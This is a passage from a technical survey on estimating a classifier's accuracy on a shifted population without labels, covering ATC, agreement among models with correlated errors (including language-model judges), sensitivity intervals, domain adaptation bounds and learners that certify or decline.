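The average confidence equals the target accuracy if and only if overconfidence on some inputs cancels underconfidence on others. Calibration on the target would guarantee this, since f would then be right on, for example, 70% of the target inputs for which it reports 70% confidence. But we can compute the average confidence without labels, so assuming that it equals the accuracy amounts to assuming a particular value for the accuracy.

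Calibration on the source does not determine accuracy on the target. Suppose f's confidence equals its source accuracy, 75% on a and 87.5% on b. Its average target confidence is then 0.42 × 0.75 + 0.58 × 0.875 = 0.8225, the same as the estimate under covariate shift. Under label shift, f is right on 43% of a's and 97% of b's, so its target accuracy is 0.74. Assuming that source calibration carries over to the target means assuming a form of covariate shift, with confidence as the only input and correctness as the label.

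Garg and colleagues describe two variants. One, from Guillory and colleagues (2021), adds the change in average confidence to the source accuracy. It allows for overconfidence, as long as the gap between confidence and accuracy is the same in both populations. If f reported 95% for every input, average confidence would give 0.95 and this variant would give the source accuracy, 0.80, and neither estimate would change with the shift.

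The other variant, from Jiang and colleagues (2021), uses agreement between two training runs instead of reported confidence. The analyst trains the same model twice with different random choices, such as the order of the training examples, and takes the rate at which the two versions agree on the target as the accuracy estimate. Suppose that for some kind of input, 80% of all possible training runs predict class 1 and the rest predict the other class. Two random runs then agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. An average run is also right 68% of the time if 80% of these inputs belong to class 1. But it is right 80% of the time if all of them do and 20% of the time if none do, while the agreement rate is still 0.68. The method therefore assumes that the share of runs that predict a class is a calibrated probability on the target.

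### Average Thresholded Confidence

Garg and colleagues' own method, Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC), uses confidence only to divide the inputs into two groups:

1. On labelled source data, find the threshold t for which the share of inputs with confidence below t equals the classifier's error rate.
2. Report the share of target inputs with confidence of t or more as the target accuracy.

The inputs above the threshold include some wrong answers, and those below it include some right ones. Subtracting the true accuracy from the estimate leaves

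P_t(f is wrong and s(x) ≥ t) − P_t(f is right and s(x) < t).

ATC is exact when the share of inputs above the threshold that are classified wrongly equals the share below it that are classified correctly, with both shares taken over all inputs. The choice of t makes these shares equal on the source, and the method assumes that they remain equal on the target. Suppose 70% of target inputs are above the threshold, so ATC reports an accuracy of 0.70. If both shares are 8%, the report is correct. If they are 15% and 3%, the true accuracy is 0.70 − 0.15 + 0.03 = 0.58.

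Without target labels, the analyst cannot observe either share. ATC has an advantage over average confidence because it depends only on the order of the confidence values, so overconfidence does no harm if the classifier still ranks its answers in the same order. ATC also beat earlier methods on most of Garg and colleagues' benchmarks, but those results do not show when the balance holds.

Garg and colleagues prove that it holds in a toy model with two input features. One feature is useful, because its sign always gives the class. The other is spurious, meaning that it is correlated with the class but does not determine it. Here is a version with numbers:

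- The useful feature is uniform between 1 and 5 for class 1, and between −5 and −1 for class 0.
- The spurious feature is 1 or −1. Its sign matches the class for 90% of the source and 30% of the target.
- The classifier adds the useful feature to twice the spurious one and predicts class 1 if the sum is positive. Its confidence increases with the sum's distance from zero.

When the spurious feature matches the class, the sum is at least 3 away from zero and the classifier is always right. When it doesn't match, the classifier is wrong if the useful feature is less than 2 away from zero, which happens for a quarter of these inputs. Mismatched inputs make up 10% of the source data, so source error is 0.10 × 0.25 = 2.5%.

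ATC sets the threshold at a distance of 0.5. None of the matched inputs fall below it, but a quarter of the mismatched inputs do, namely those whose useful feature is between 1.5 and 2.5 away from zero. In the target, the error rate and the share below the threshold both rise to 0.70 × 0.25 = 0.175, so ATC correctly estimates the accuracy as 0.825.

The theorem covers every linear classifier that gives the useful feature positive weight, and any strength of the spurious correlation in the target. The proof relies on the errors and the inputs below the threshold all coming from the same group. The shift changes the size of that group but not its composition, so the error rate and the share of inputs below the threshold change by the same factor. With 10,000 labelled source examples, a tenth of them mismatched, the theorem guarantees an estimate within about seven percentage points, with 95%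 probability.

Garg and colleagues also show how the method fails. If the useful feature has a narrower range in the target, ATC can overestimate accuracy. In the numerical version, with 30% of the target matched, the results are:

| Distance of the useful feature from zero in the target | True accuracy | ATC estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5, as in the source | 0.825 | 0.825 |
| 1 to 3 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
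| 1 to 2 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| 2 to 5 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

Narrowing the range doesn't change ATC's error until the upper end falls below 2.5. After that, narrowing removes right answers below the threshold but no wrong answers above it. In the last row, the range narrows from the lower end instead, and ATC underestimates the accuracy.

The sign of the useful feature gives the class in both populations, so covariate shift holds in every row, and the source covers all of these inputs. Weighting the source examples would therefore give the right accuracy in every row, including the two where ATC fails. The theorem shows that ATC can work without estimating weights, but it does not make accuracy identifiable under a shift that the earlier assumptions could not handle.

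### Three models with independent errors

With several models, an analyst can estimate accuracy from how often they agree. Take two classes and three models, where model i has target accuracy p_i on each class. Suppose that, among inputs of the same class, whether one model is right is independent of whether the others are. Models i and j agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

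A_ij = p_i · p_j + (1 − p_i)(1 − p_j).

Let c_i = 2p_i − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect model. Substituting p_i = (1 + c_i)/2 gives

2A_ij − 1 = c_i · c_j.

Three models give three such products, and dividing the product of two by the third isolates one model:

c_1² = (2A_12 − 1)(2A_13 − 1)/(2A_23 − 1).

For example, models with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 agree at rates of 0.74, 0.66 and 0.62. An analyst who sees only these rates computes c_1² = 0.48 × 0.32/0.24 = 0.64, so c_1 = 0.8 and p_1 = 0.9. The other two accuracies follow from c_2 = 0.48/0.8 = 0.6 and c_3 = 0.32/0.8 = 0.4. The calculation uses no labels from either population and does not depend on how the target differs from the source.

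However, c_1 could be −0.8, which would give accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 with the same agreement rates. This is the same ambiguity as in worlds 1 and 2, since reversing every label leaves the models' predictions unchanged. To rule this out, the analyst needs to know that most of the models do better than guessing.

Two models are not enough, because their agreement rate gives one equation for two unknown accuracies. An agreement rate of 0.74 fits accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8, 0.98 and 0.75, or 1 and 0.74. If both models do better than guessing, each accuracy can be anything from 0.74 to 1.

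A third model that barely beats guessing helps little in practice. If its accuracy were 0.55 instead of 0.7, an error of 0.01 in its agreement rate with model 2 would change the estimate of model 1's accuracy from 0.90 to about 0.85 or 0.99, depending on the direction of the error.

### Different accuracy on each class

The assumption of equal accuracy on both classes is convenient but often false. The running example's classifier is right on 90% of class 0 and 70% of class 1. If three independent models had these accuracies, each pair would agree on 62.8% of the target under label shift, and the formula above would give an accuracy of 0.753 instead of the true 0.74.

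Medical statisticians studied the general problem for diagnostic tests whose error rates on ill and healthy people are both unknown. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, compare the number of unknowns with the number of observable frequencies. Three tests can produce eight patterns of results, whose frequencies add up to 1, so seven are independent. There are also seven unknowns, namely the share of ill people and two error rates for each test. Two tests give only three independent frequencies for five unknowns.

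Hui and Walter show that two tests can be enough when used in two populations with different shares of ill people. If each test's error rates are the same in both populations, there are six frequencies and six unknowns. Label shift implies equal error rates in populations with different disease rates, so this design replaces the third test with an assumption about the shift.

Hui and Walter applied the design to two tuberculosis tests, using 555 people in a school district and 1,322 at a sanatorium. The tests missed an estimated 3.4% and 3.1% of cases, close to the 3.0% and 3.3% found among 362 patients with culture-confirmed disease. This agreement is encouraging, but the 362 patients came from the same study as the sanatorium data. Hui and Walter consider independent errors reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but both of their tests rely on a skin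 reaction on the arm.

Dawid and Skene (1979) had already treated the true class as a hidden variable and estimated the error rates of several observers. Their algorithm starts with guessed labels, uses them to estimate each observer's error rates, revises the labels and repeats. According to *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014), it is guaranteed only to reach a local maximum of the likelihood, which may not be the best solution.

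Jaffe and colleagues solve the two-class problem more directly, using covariances instead of agreement rates. Suppose the clinic has two more classifiers that work from other tests and have the same class accuracies as f. Let q be the target share of class 0, and let d be a classifier's accuracy on class 0 plus its accuracy on class 1, minus 1. Under label shift, the calculation goes as follows:

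1. Each classifier predicts class 1 for 58% of the target, and any two both do so for 39.4%. The covariance of their predictions is 0.394 − 0.58² = 0.0576, which equals q(1 − q)d².
2. For each input, take each classifier's prediction (0 or 1), subtract 0.58 and multiply the three results. The average product is −0.0207, which equals q(1 − q)(2q − 1)d³.
3. Dividing the second number by 0.0576 to the power 1.5 removes d and leaves (2q − 1)/√(q(1 − q)) = −1.5. This gives q = 0.2 and d = 0.6.
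4. The share of class 1 predictions, 0.58, equals the error rate on class 0 plus (1 − q)d, or 0.48. The error rate on class 0 is therefore 0.10, and the accuracies are 90% and 70%.

Target accuracy is therefore 0.74, as before, but this time the analyst did not have to assume label shift. Under covariate shift, the same steps would have given 0.8225, provided the three classifiers' errors were still independent within each class. There is again a second solution, with the labels reversed and an accuracy of 0.26. Jaffe and colleagues exclude it by assuming that more than half of the classifiers do better than guessing.

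The result applies to these three classifiers. It doesn't determine P_t(y|x), so the accuracy of a fourth classifier that uses other parts of the input can remain unknown.

### Three views of one input

Steinhardt and Liang (2016), in *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, extend the idea to any number of classes and to losses other than the error rate. They use one model whose input has three parts, called views. Their theorem requires that:

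- the three views are independent given the class, in the target;
- the loss is a sum of one term for each view, plus a term that does not depend on the label;
- every class occurs in the target, and within each view the average outputs for the different classes are linearly independent.

Under these conditions, unlabelled target inputs determine the class frequencies and each view's average loss terms for each class. The theorem requires neither covariate shift nor label shift, and the source and target need not overlap. The number of inputs needed grows with the number of classes but does not depend on the number of input variables.

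The analyst still has to match the recovered classes to their names. Steinhardt and Liang give the example of a digit classifier used after the meanings of 0 and 1 are swapped, a change that cannot be detected from unlabelled data. They choose the matching with the smallest loss and call the result the "optimistic risk". It equals the true risk if the model is at least roughly aligned with the correct labels.

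Summed losses include the log loss, which many neural networks minimise in training, and the sum of the views' separate error rates. The accuracy of a combined prediction is not such a sum, but independence lets us calculate it. For example, a majority vote of three independent models with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 is right when at least two of them are right, which has a probability of 0.902.

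Steinhardt and Liang tested the method on handwritten digits. They built each image from three random images of the same digit, taking every third pixel from each, and made the target images progressively dimmer away from the centre. The estimates stayed accurate as the distortion increased. But this construction guaranteed independent views, so the experiment does not measure how often real inputs have them.

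The views of an ordinary image are unlikely to be independent given the class. For example, people write the digit 4 in more than one way, and the left half of an image helps predict which way the right half is written. Steinhardt and Liang allow for this by treating each way of writing a digit as a separate hidden class. The views must then be independent within each hidden class, and the model's outputs must distinguish these classes. Steinhardt and Liang call the three-view assumption the most restrictive part of their framework, and leave open whether estimation is possible when views are somewhat dependent.

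### What shared errors do to the estimate

If the three models are copies of one another, every agreement rate is 1, and the formula gives an accuracy of 100% for all three, even if they are wrong on most inputs.

For partly shared errors, let Cov_ij be the covariance between model i being right and model j being right. Then

2A_ij − 1 = c_i · c_j + 4 · Cov_ij.

Shared errors make models agree more often, which raises the method's estimates of their accuracy. Suppose three models are each right 80% of the time, but the errors of the first two have a correlation of 0.5, while the third's errors are independent of theirs. The method estimates an accuracy of 91% for the first two and 72% for the third, so an analyst choosing the best of the three would reject the third.

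Models' errors can be correlated even when no model copies another, because some inputs are harder than others. If three models are always right on the easy half of the inputs and each is independently right 60% of the time on the hard half, each has an accuracy of 0.80. Any two of them agree at a rate of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.52 = 0.76, and a method that assumes independent errors across all inputs would estimate their accuracy at 0.86.

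With four models, the analyst can check part of the assumption. Independence implies that c_1c_2 · c_3c_4 = c_1c_3 · c_2c_4, and the analyst can compute all four products from the agreement rates. The check can detect errors shared by two of the models, but not errors shared by all of them. Suppose several models detect a shadow independently, the first three with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. In the target, the shadow gives the right diagnosis for only 75% of ill patients and 75% of healthy ones. The agreement rates are the same as before and pass every such check, but the first three models' accuracies at detecting the disease are 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60.

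Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, find the same limit for models that predict numbers. Subtracting one prediction from another cancels any error that both contain, so disagreements reveal only how the errors differ. Treating the dependence between errors as unknown does not solve the problem either. *Agreement Rate Initialized Maximum Likelihood Estimator for Ensemble Classifier Aggregation* (2018) points out that m models then have 2^m − 1 separate and joint error rates (8,191 for 13 models), which is more than the number of equations.

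Labelled source data can show whether the models' errors were independent in the source. If they were, and label shift holds, they are still independent in the target, because the distribution of inputs within each class has not changed. Under other shifts they may not be. For example, if a new scanner blurs some images, three models that used to err independently may all fail on the blurred ones.

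### How correlated are the errors of current models?

Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On a second dataset, with 349 models and usually more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

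An analyst cannot always tell which models are related. Kim and colleagues found that one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although no public information linked the two models.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, provide figures that fit the two-class derivation. Their models act as judges that choose the better of two responses, and the correct choice is known. The table gives each group's average accuracy and average error correlation on two datasets. The last column applies the covariance formula, treating all judges in a group as equally accurate, whichever response is correct, and all pairs as equally correlated:

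| Judges | Dataset | Accuracy | Error correlation | Accuracy inferred from agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open-weight models | RewardBench | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.77 |
| Five open-weight models | PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | RewardBench | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.91 |

In the last row, a 29% error rate would appear to be 9%. The three models come from different companies, so using different providers does not make the models' errors independent.

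The cause of these shared errors is not clear. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) studied repeated samples from the same model in a card game and attributed most of the shared errors to some cases being harder than others. Differences in difficulty alone predicted joint errors at 3.8 to 11.2 times the rate expected under independence. But when Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how difficult each RewardBench pair was for the open-weight models, the correlation between the stronger models hardly changed.

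Average pairwise correlation may also understate how often every model fails at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that all 15 models in a pool were wrong on about 3% of questions, far more than a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlation predicted. That figure comes from only 16 of 480 questions in one set and 6 of 200 in another, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

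Mixing strong and weak models reduces the correlation between their errors. On RewardBench, Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.07 between a stronger model and an open-weight one. But the open-weight models share errors with each other. If an analyst combined one model of 92% accuracy with two of 66%, and their errors had the average correlations, the method would estimate the strong model's accuracy at about 79%.

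Another option is to measure the error correlation on labelled source data and correct for it. For equally accurate models with the same error correlation ρ between every pair, the corrected formula is

c² = (2A − 1 − ρ)/(1 − ρ).

Suppose RewardBench is the source and PKU-SafeRLHF is the target. Correcting with the source correlation of 0.56 lowers the estimate for the three stronger models from 0.91 to 0.75, much closer to the true value of 0.71. For the open-weight models, the estimate falls from 0.80 to 0.72, and the true value is 0.65. But the correction assumes that the error correlation is the same in both populations, which is again an assumption about the shift.

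## What can be guaranteed when an assumption holds only roughly?

Covariate shift and label shift each determine a single accuracy if they hold exactly. Often an analyst can defend only a weaker claim, such as that P(y|x) has not changed much. Many distributions are then compatible with the data and the assumption, so accuracy is only partially identified. The analyst can report an interval whose width depends on how large a change they allow.

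### Limits on the change in P(y|x)

Under covariate shift, 75% of the running example's target a's belong to class 0 and 87.5% of its b's belong to class 1. Suppose each of these figures may be off by at most 0.1. The classifier is then right on 65% to 85% of a's and on 77.5% to 97.5% of b's, so its accuracy lies between

0.42 × 0.65 + 0.58 × 0.775 = 0.7225 and 0.42 × 0.85 + 0.58 × 0.975 = 0.9225.

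This is the covariate-shift value of 0.8225, plus or minus 0.1. The margin is the same for any mix of inputs, unless one of the probabilities would fall outside 0 to 1.

A fixed margin treats a rise in risk from 50% to 60% like a rise from 1% to 11%, although the second makes a rare disease eleven times as common. Limiting the change in the odds avoids this. Let o(x) be the source odds that f is right on x, which are 3 to 1 for a and 7 to 1 for b. With two classes, if the shift multiplies or divides these odds by at most Γ, accuracy lies between

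Σ_x P_t(x) · o(x)/(o(x) + Γ) and Σ_x P_t(x) · Γo(x)/(1 + Γo(x)).

| Largest factor Γ | f right on a's | f right on b's | Accuracy of f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (covariate shift) | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.8225 |
| 2 | 0.60 to 0.86 | 0.78 to 0.93 | 0.70 to 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.43 to 0.92 | 0.64 to 0.97 | 0.55 to 0.95 |
| No limit | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

These intervals are sharp, because each endpoint is the accuracy under some compatible law. The label-shift law multiplies the odds of disease by exactly 4, from 1:3 to 4:3 for a and from 7:1 to 28:1 for b. Choosing Γ = 2 would have excluded this law, even though its accuracy, 0.74, happens to lie inside the interval for Γ = 2.

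The data do not determine Γ, because laws with a factor of 1, 4 or 100 can all produce 42% a's and 58% b's. Examples of plausible changes can give a sense of scale. When the target patients with input a were older than those in the source, their risk rose from 25% to 34%, which multiplied the odds by about 1.5. The new scanner that added shadows to 30% of clear scans left the odds for a unchanged but divided those for b by about 3.3. Differences between several earlier populations with labelled data are another guide, but the next population may differ by more.

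The clinic can also start from the lowest accuracy at which it would keep using the classifier and solve for Γ. If that accuracy is 75%, the lower end of the interval reaches it when Γ is about 1.57. The clinic can then ask whether a larger change is plausible, which is easier to discuss than whether P(y|x) is exactly the same.

### A sensitivity analysis for prediction models

In *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models*, the medical statisticians Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh (2023) develop a version of this method in which the odds change by the same factor, e^η, at every input. They call this model an exponential tilt. Setting η to 0 gives covariate shift. They know of no earlier sensitivity analysis for a prediction model's performance in a new population.

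With two classes, this is the same model as factorizable joint shift, and e^η is the ratio r from that discussion. Since the target inputs do not determine r, Steingrimsson and colleagues vary it over a plausible range instead of estimating it. They compute the classifier's performance at each value and report how much the performance changes.

The interval is much narrower if the odds of disease change by the same factor r for every input. If r can be anything from 1/4 to 4, the accuracy of f lies between 0.74 and 0.82, compared with 0.55 to 0.95 when the factor may differ between inputs. Raising the odds everywhere makes f less reliable on a's but more reliable on b's, and the two effects partly cancel. But the narrower interval can miss the true accuracy if the factor does differ. The new scanner changes the odds for b but not for a, and the resulting accuracy of 0.71 is outside the narrower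 interval.

Steingrimsson and colleagues suggest choosing the range for r by asking how common the outcome could be in the target. In the running example, if between 50% and 70% of target patients have the disease, r lies between about 0.47 and 1.87, and accuracy lies between 0.80 and 0.82. Doctors are more likely to have an opinion about the disease rate than about r.

The factor r also measures selection, because among patients with the same scan, the odds of belonging to the target rather than the source are r times as high for the ill as for the healthy. r is probably above 1 at a specialist hospital that receives referrals partly because of unrecorded symptoms.

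The doubly robust estimator for covariate shift can lose its double robustness at other values of η. Steingrimsson and colleagues show that its simplest extension needs a correct model of P_s(y|x), even when the weights are correct. They restore double robustness by modelling the selection odds differently.

### The domain adaptation bound

Sensitivity intervals limit the change in P(y|x) input by input. An older guarantee instead assumes that a single classifier would work well on both populations. Its standard form comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues' *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010). Writing error for one minus accuracy, it is

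error_t(f) ≤ error_s(f) + ½d + λ.

The first term is the source error, which labelled source data determine. The second is ½d, where d is the HΔH divergence between the source and target input distributions. This term is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in a chosen family H, between how often the pair disagrees in the source and how often it disagrees in the target. It involves no labels, so it can be estimated from unlabelled inputs.

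The third term, λ, is the joint error of the best single classifier. For each classifier in H, add its source error to its target error, and let f* be the classifier with the smallest sum. That sum is λ. The proof has three steps:

1. On the target, f can be wrong only where it disagrees with f* or where f* is wrong. So error_t(f) ≤ P_t(f ≠ f*) + error_t(f*).
2. The rate at which f and f* disagree differs between the populations by at most ½d. So P_t(f ≠ f*) ≤ P_s(f ≠ f*) + ½d.
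3. Where f and f* disagree on the source, at least one is wrong. So P_s(f ≠ f*) ≤ error_s(f) + error_s(f*).

Adding these up gives the bound, with λ = error_s(f*) + error_t(f*).

The target error of f* depends on the target labels, so λ cannot be computed without them. In the running example, let H contain all four classifiers on the inputs a and b. Two classifiers that differ only on b disagree on 40% of the source and 58% of the target, which makes ½d = 0.18. The source error of f is 0.20, so the bound is 0.38 + λ. Here are four target laws with the same observations:

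| Target law | λ | Bound on error | True error of f |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 (f always right) | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0 |
| Covariate shift | 0.38 | 0.76 | 0.18 |
| Label shift | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.26 |
| World 2 (f always wrong) | 0.80 | 1.18 | 1 |

Knowing λ would still not help much here, because the source labels are noisy. Every classifier errs on at least 20% of the source, so λ is at least 0.20. The bound is loose even without any shift. If the target were identical to the source, d would be 0 and λ would be 0.40, so the bound would allow an error of 0.60 for a classifier known to have an error of 0.20. The bound is more useful when some classifier is nearly perfect on both populations.

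The source error and ½d can both be zero while f fails completely, as in the four-point example if f uses the second coordinate but the first is the invariant one. For classifiers based on the second coordinate, λ is 1. The same failure occurs in the twelve-point example, even though covariate shift holds there. A method that changes the features or the source weights to reduce d can therefore increase λ without the analyst noticing. Stavropoulos (2026) makes this point about reweighting in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* and notes that the increase can be arbitrarily large.

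Stavropoulos also tightens the bound. He replaces the first two terms with a single quantity, the shift multiaccuracy error, which is the largest value over classifiers g in H of

P_t(f ≠ g) − error_s(g).

By definition, the rate at which f and f* disagree on the target is at most error_s(f*) plus this quantity. Substituting that into step 1 gives a target error of at most this quantity plus λ. In the running example, the classifier that reverses every prediction of f gives the largest value. It disagrees with f on all of the target and errs on 80% of the source, so the quantity is 1 − 0.80 = 0.20. The bound still depends on the unknown λ, but it improves from 0.38 + λ to 0.20 + λ. Under label shift, it falls from 0.84 to 0.66.

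He proposes training classifiers to have a small shift multiaccuracy error, but a classifier with a better guarantee can have a higher actual error. In the running example without a shift, a classifier could pick labels at random with the source probabilities, giving class 0 to 75% of a's and class 1 to 87.5% of b's. Its shift multiaccuracy error would be zero, so its bound would be 0.40, compared with 0.60 for f. Its actual error, however, would be 31%, compared with 20% for f.

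### Replacing λ with a trained critic

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, try to obtain a bound that an analyst can compute for a neural network. (Garg also led the work on ATC.) Their starting point is that the true labels can be treated as the output of another classifier, y*. Define the disagreement discrepancy between f and any classifier g as

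Δ(f, g) = P_t(f ≠ g) − P_s(f ≠ g).

Since disagreeing with y* means being wrong, error_t(f) = error_s(f) + Δ(f, y*) exactly. The last term is unknown, so the method looks for a classifier that makes it look as bad as it plausibly could be:

1. Train a second classifier g, the critic, to agree with f on source inputs and disagree with f on target inputs.
2. On inputs not used for this training, measure Δ(f, g).
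3. Report the source error plus Δ(f, g), plus an allowance for sampling error, as the upper bound on target error.

The critic is a linear classifier on features the network computes or on its logits, the scores it gives each class before turning them into probabilities. If no critic of this kind can disagree with f much more on the target than on the source, Rosenfeld and Garg expect that the true labels won't either.

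This expectation is their assumption, Δ(f, y*) ≤ Δ(f, g), and it is why they call the bound "almost" provable. Given the assumption, the rest follows from a standard inequality for sample averages. With n_s source and n_t target inputs, the allowance for a failure probability of δ is

√((n_s + 4n_t) · log(1/δ) / (2n_s n_t)).

For δ = 0.01, this is about 3.4 percentage points with 10,000 inputs from each population and 15 points with 500.

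In the running example, the best critic agrees with f on a's and disagrees on b's, which gives Δ = 0.58 − 0.40 = 0.18. The bound on error is 0.38, so accuracy is at least 0.62. This holds under covariate shift, under label shift and with the new scanner, but fails in world 2, where Δ(f, y*) is 0.80. The method drops λ from the domain adaptation bound and assumes instead that Δ(f, y*) is no larger than the critic's Δ.

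As Rosenfeld and Garg acknowledge, the assumption is equivalent to the bound apart from sampling error, so assuming it is no weaker than assuming the bound. They argue that its advantage is clarity, because an analyst can ask whether a simple classifier could represent a labelling at least as harmful as the true one. The assumption holds for the best critic whenever the critic's family contains the true labelling rule.

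Finding the best critic is computationally intractable, so the assumption has to hold for the critic that training finds. A poorly trained critic makes the bound too optimistic. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore designed a training loss for disagreement that is convex in the logits. On held-out inputs, critics trained with it reached an average discrepancy of 0.33, compared with 0.17 for one earlier loss and 0.32 for another.

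They tested the method on 11 image benchmarks, including satellite photographs and tumour images from different hospitals. The table shows how often the estimated error was at least as large as the true error, and the average gap between them in percentage points. "Adversarial" refers to training methods that make source and target features hard to tell apart.

| Method | Bound held, other training | Bound held, adversarial | Distance, other training | Distance, adversarial |
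|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic on all features | 100% | 100% | 28.1 | 19.2 |
| Critic on logits | 98.9% | 75.0% | 14.9 | 9.5 |
| Critic on logits, no sampling allowance | 75.6% | 43.3% | 8.9 | 6.4 |
| ATC | 28.9% | 13.3% | 6.7 | 8.5 |

ATC aims to be close on average, so it should not be expected to hold as a bound. But in the first column, it also overestimated accuracy in 71% of cases, by about eight points on average. The critic on logits almost never overestimated accuracy, but its estimates were more than twice as far from the true accuracy as ATC's. Rosenfeld and Garg call its average accuracy comparable to that of the other methods, which is too favorable a description of these figures.

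The 75% in the adversarial column has a clear cause, which they predicted. A critic with discrepancy Δ can be used to test which population an input came from. Labeling an input "target" whenever f and the critic disagree is correct with probability (1 + Δ)/2 when the populations are equally represented. Adversarial training removes the features that would make such a test work, so it also removes the critics that could reveal a large error. It does not restrict the true labels, so the error can still be large. When the bound failed for these networks, it overstated accuracy by 4.75 points on average.

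A simpler correction comes close to the critic's performance. Rosenfeld and Garg shifted ATC's estimates by a constant, which they chose using all benchmarks but one so that 95% of the estimates would be safe. On the remaining benchmark, 94.4% of the shifted estimates were safe, and their average distance from the truth was about the same as for the critic on logits. But when the estimates failed, the shifted ATC overstated accuracy by almost nine points and the critic by 0.1.

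Target labels can sometimes confirm the assumption afterwards. Among the larger test sets without adversarial training, they confirmed it for 55.7% of shifts when the critic used all features and for 25.7% when it used logits. The paper's introduction mentions only that the proof succeeds for more than half, which matches the all-features figure, but its main results use logits. The remaining cases are inconclusive, because the bound can hold even when there is too little data to prove the assumption. All the benchmarks are image collections, and the same targets recur with several training methods, so the 98.9% figure is weaker evidence about a new kind of data than it appears.

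### Algorithms that certify or decline

Another approach is to let the algorithm refuse. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, study learners that receive labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs, and then either decline or output a classifier. They require two properties, each with high probability:

- Soundness: if the learner outputs a classifier, its target error is at most ε.
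- Completeness: if the target inputs have the same distribution as the source inputs, the learner does not decline.

Without the second property, a learner could satisfy the first by always declining. The target inputs may otherwise have any distribution, and the source need not cover them. But the basic version makes the strong assumption that a single function from a known class, such as the linear classifiers, gives the correct label for every input in both populations, so λ is zero. The algorithms also need the source inputs to have a convenient distribution, such as a normal one.

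One of their methods uses what they call the disagreement region. Suppose inputs lie on a circle and a straight line through the centre separates the classes. Labelled source points from all around the circle might determine the line's direction to within two degrees. The remaining candidate lines then disagree only on two opposite arcs of two degrees each. If 1% of target inputs fall in these arcs, every candidate has a target error of at most 1%, and the learner can certify that bound. If 40% fall there, the learner declines to certify.

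Another method compares moments, which are averages of products of input variables. The learner declines if any moment up to a chosen degree differs noticeably between source and target. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the source labels and uses the polynomial's sign as its prediction. This works because the squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so its average depends only on moments. If the moments match, two polynomials that are close on the source are also close on the target. The method requires the labelling function to lie between two polynomials that are close on the source. Klivans and colleagues prove that such polynomials exist for several classes of functions, including small decision trees.

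The certificate applies to the classifier that the learner outputs, but accuracy estimation starts with a given f. The certified classifier can still serve as a reference for f, as a classifier based on invariant features did earlier, because the error of f is within ε of the rate at which the two disagree on the target.

When no function fits both populations perfectly, the guarantee includes λ again. For the moment method, Klivans and colleagues prove a target error of at most 32λ + ε, a bound that exceeds 100% and is therefore useless once λ is above about 3%. *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2024) removes the large constant under a weaker condition on the polynomials. Stavropoulos's later version guarantees λ + ε, using the randomised classifiers described above.

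No algorithm can do substantially better than λ, even with unlimited data. Klivans and colleagues prove this with a pair of targets like worlds 1 and 2. Both have the same input distribution as the source, but in the second all the labels are reversed. A learner that is complete and sound must accept the first target and classify it accurately. It therefore usually accepts the second target too, with a classifier that is wrong on almost everything, and λ for that target is 1. So accepting a target is no evidence that its labels have stayed the same.

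Their other lower bounds hold even when λ is zero. One concerns monotone functions of d binary features, where switching a feature on can change the label from 0 to 1 but never from 1 to 0. For errors and failure probabilities of at most 10%, and large enough d, any such learner needs at least 2^(0.04d) source examples or as many target inputs. For d = 1,000, that is about a trillion. The same bound holds for classifying points as inside or outside a convex region when the source is normally distributed. Ordinary learning without a shift needs far fewer examples for both classes. These results rule out a general procedure for turning any good learning algorithm into one that can certify its own accuracy on a new population.

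Linear classifiers do not have this problem, but certifying them can still take a long time. For a normal source with λ = 0, Klivans and colleagues give an algorithm whose running time grows as d^(O(log 1/ε)). Stavropoulos shows that when λ may be positive, algorithms that use the data only through approximate averages, as most common methods do, need time at least d^(Ω(1/ε)) to achieve his stronger guarantee.

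Completeness is a weak promise, because it covers only targets whose inputs have not shifted. According to *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024), the first algorithms could decline after detecting a minuscule change. Its own learners must also accept shifts up to a chosen size θ. This tolerance costs accuracy. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) gives the earlier error guarantee as

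λ_test + (λ_train + opt_train)/η + η + θ + ε,

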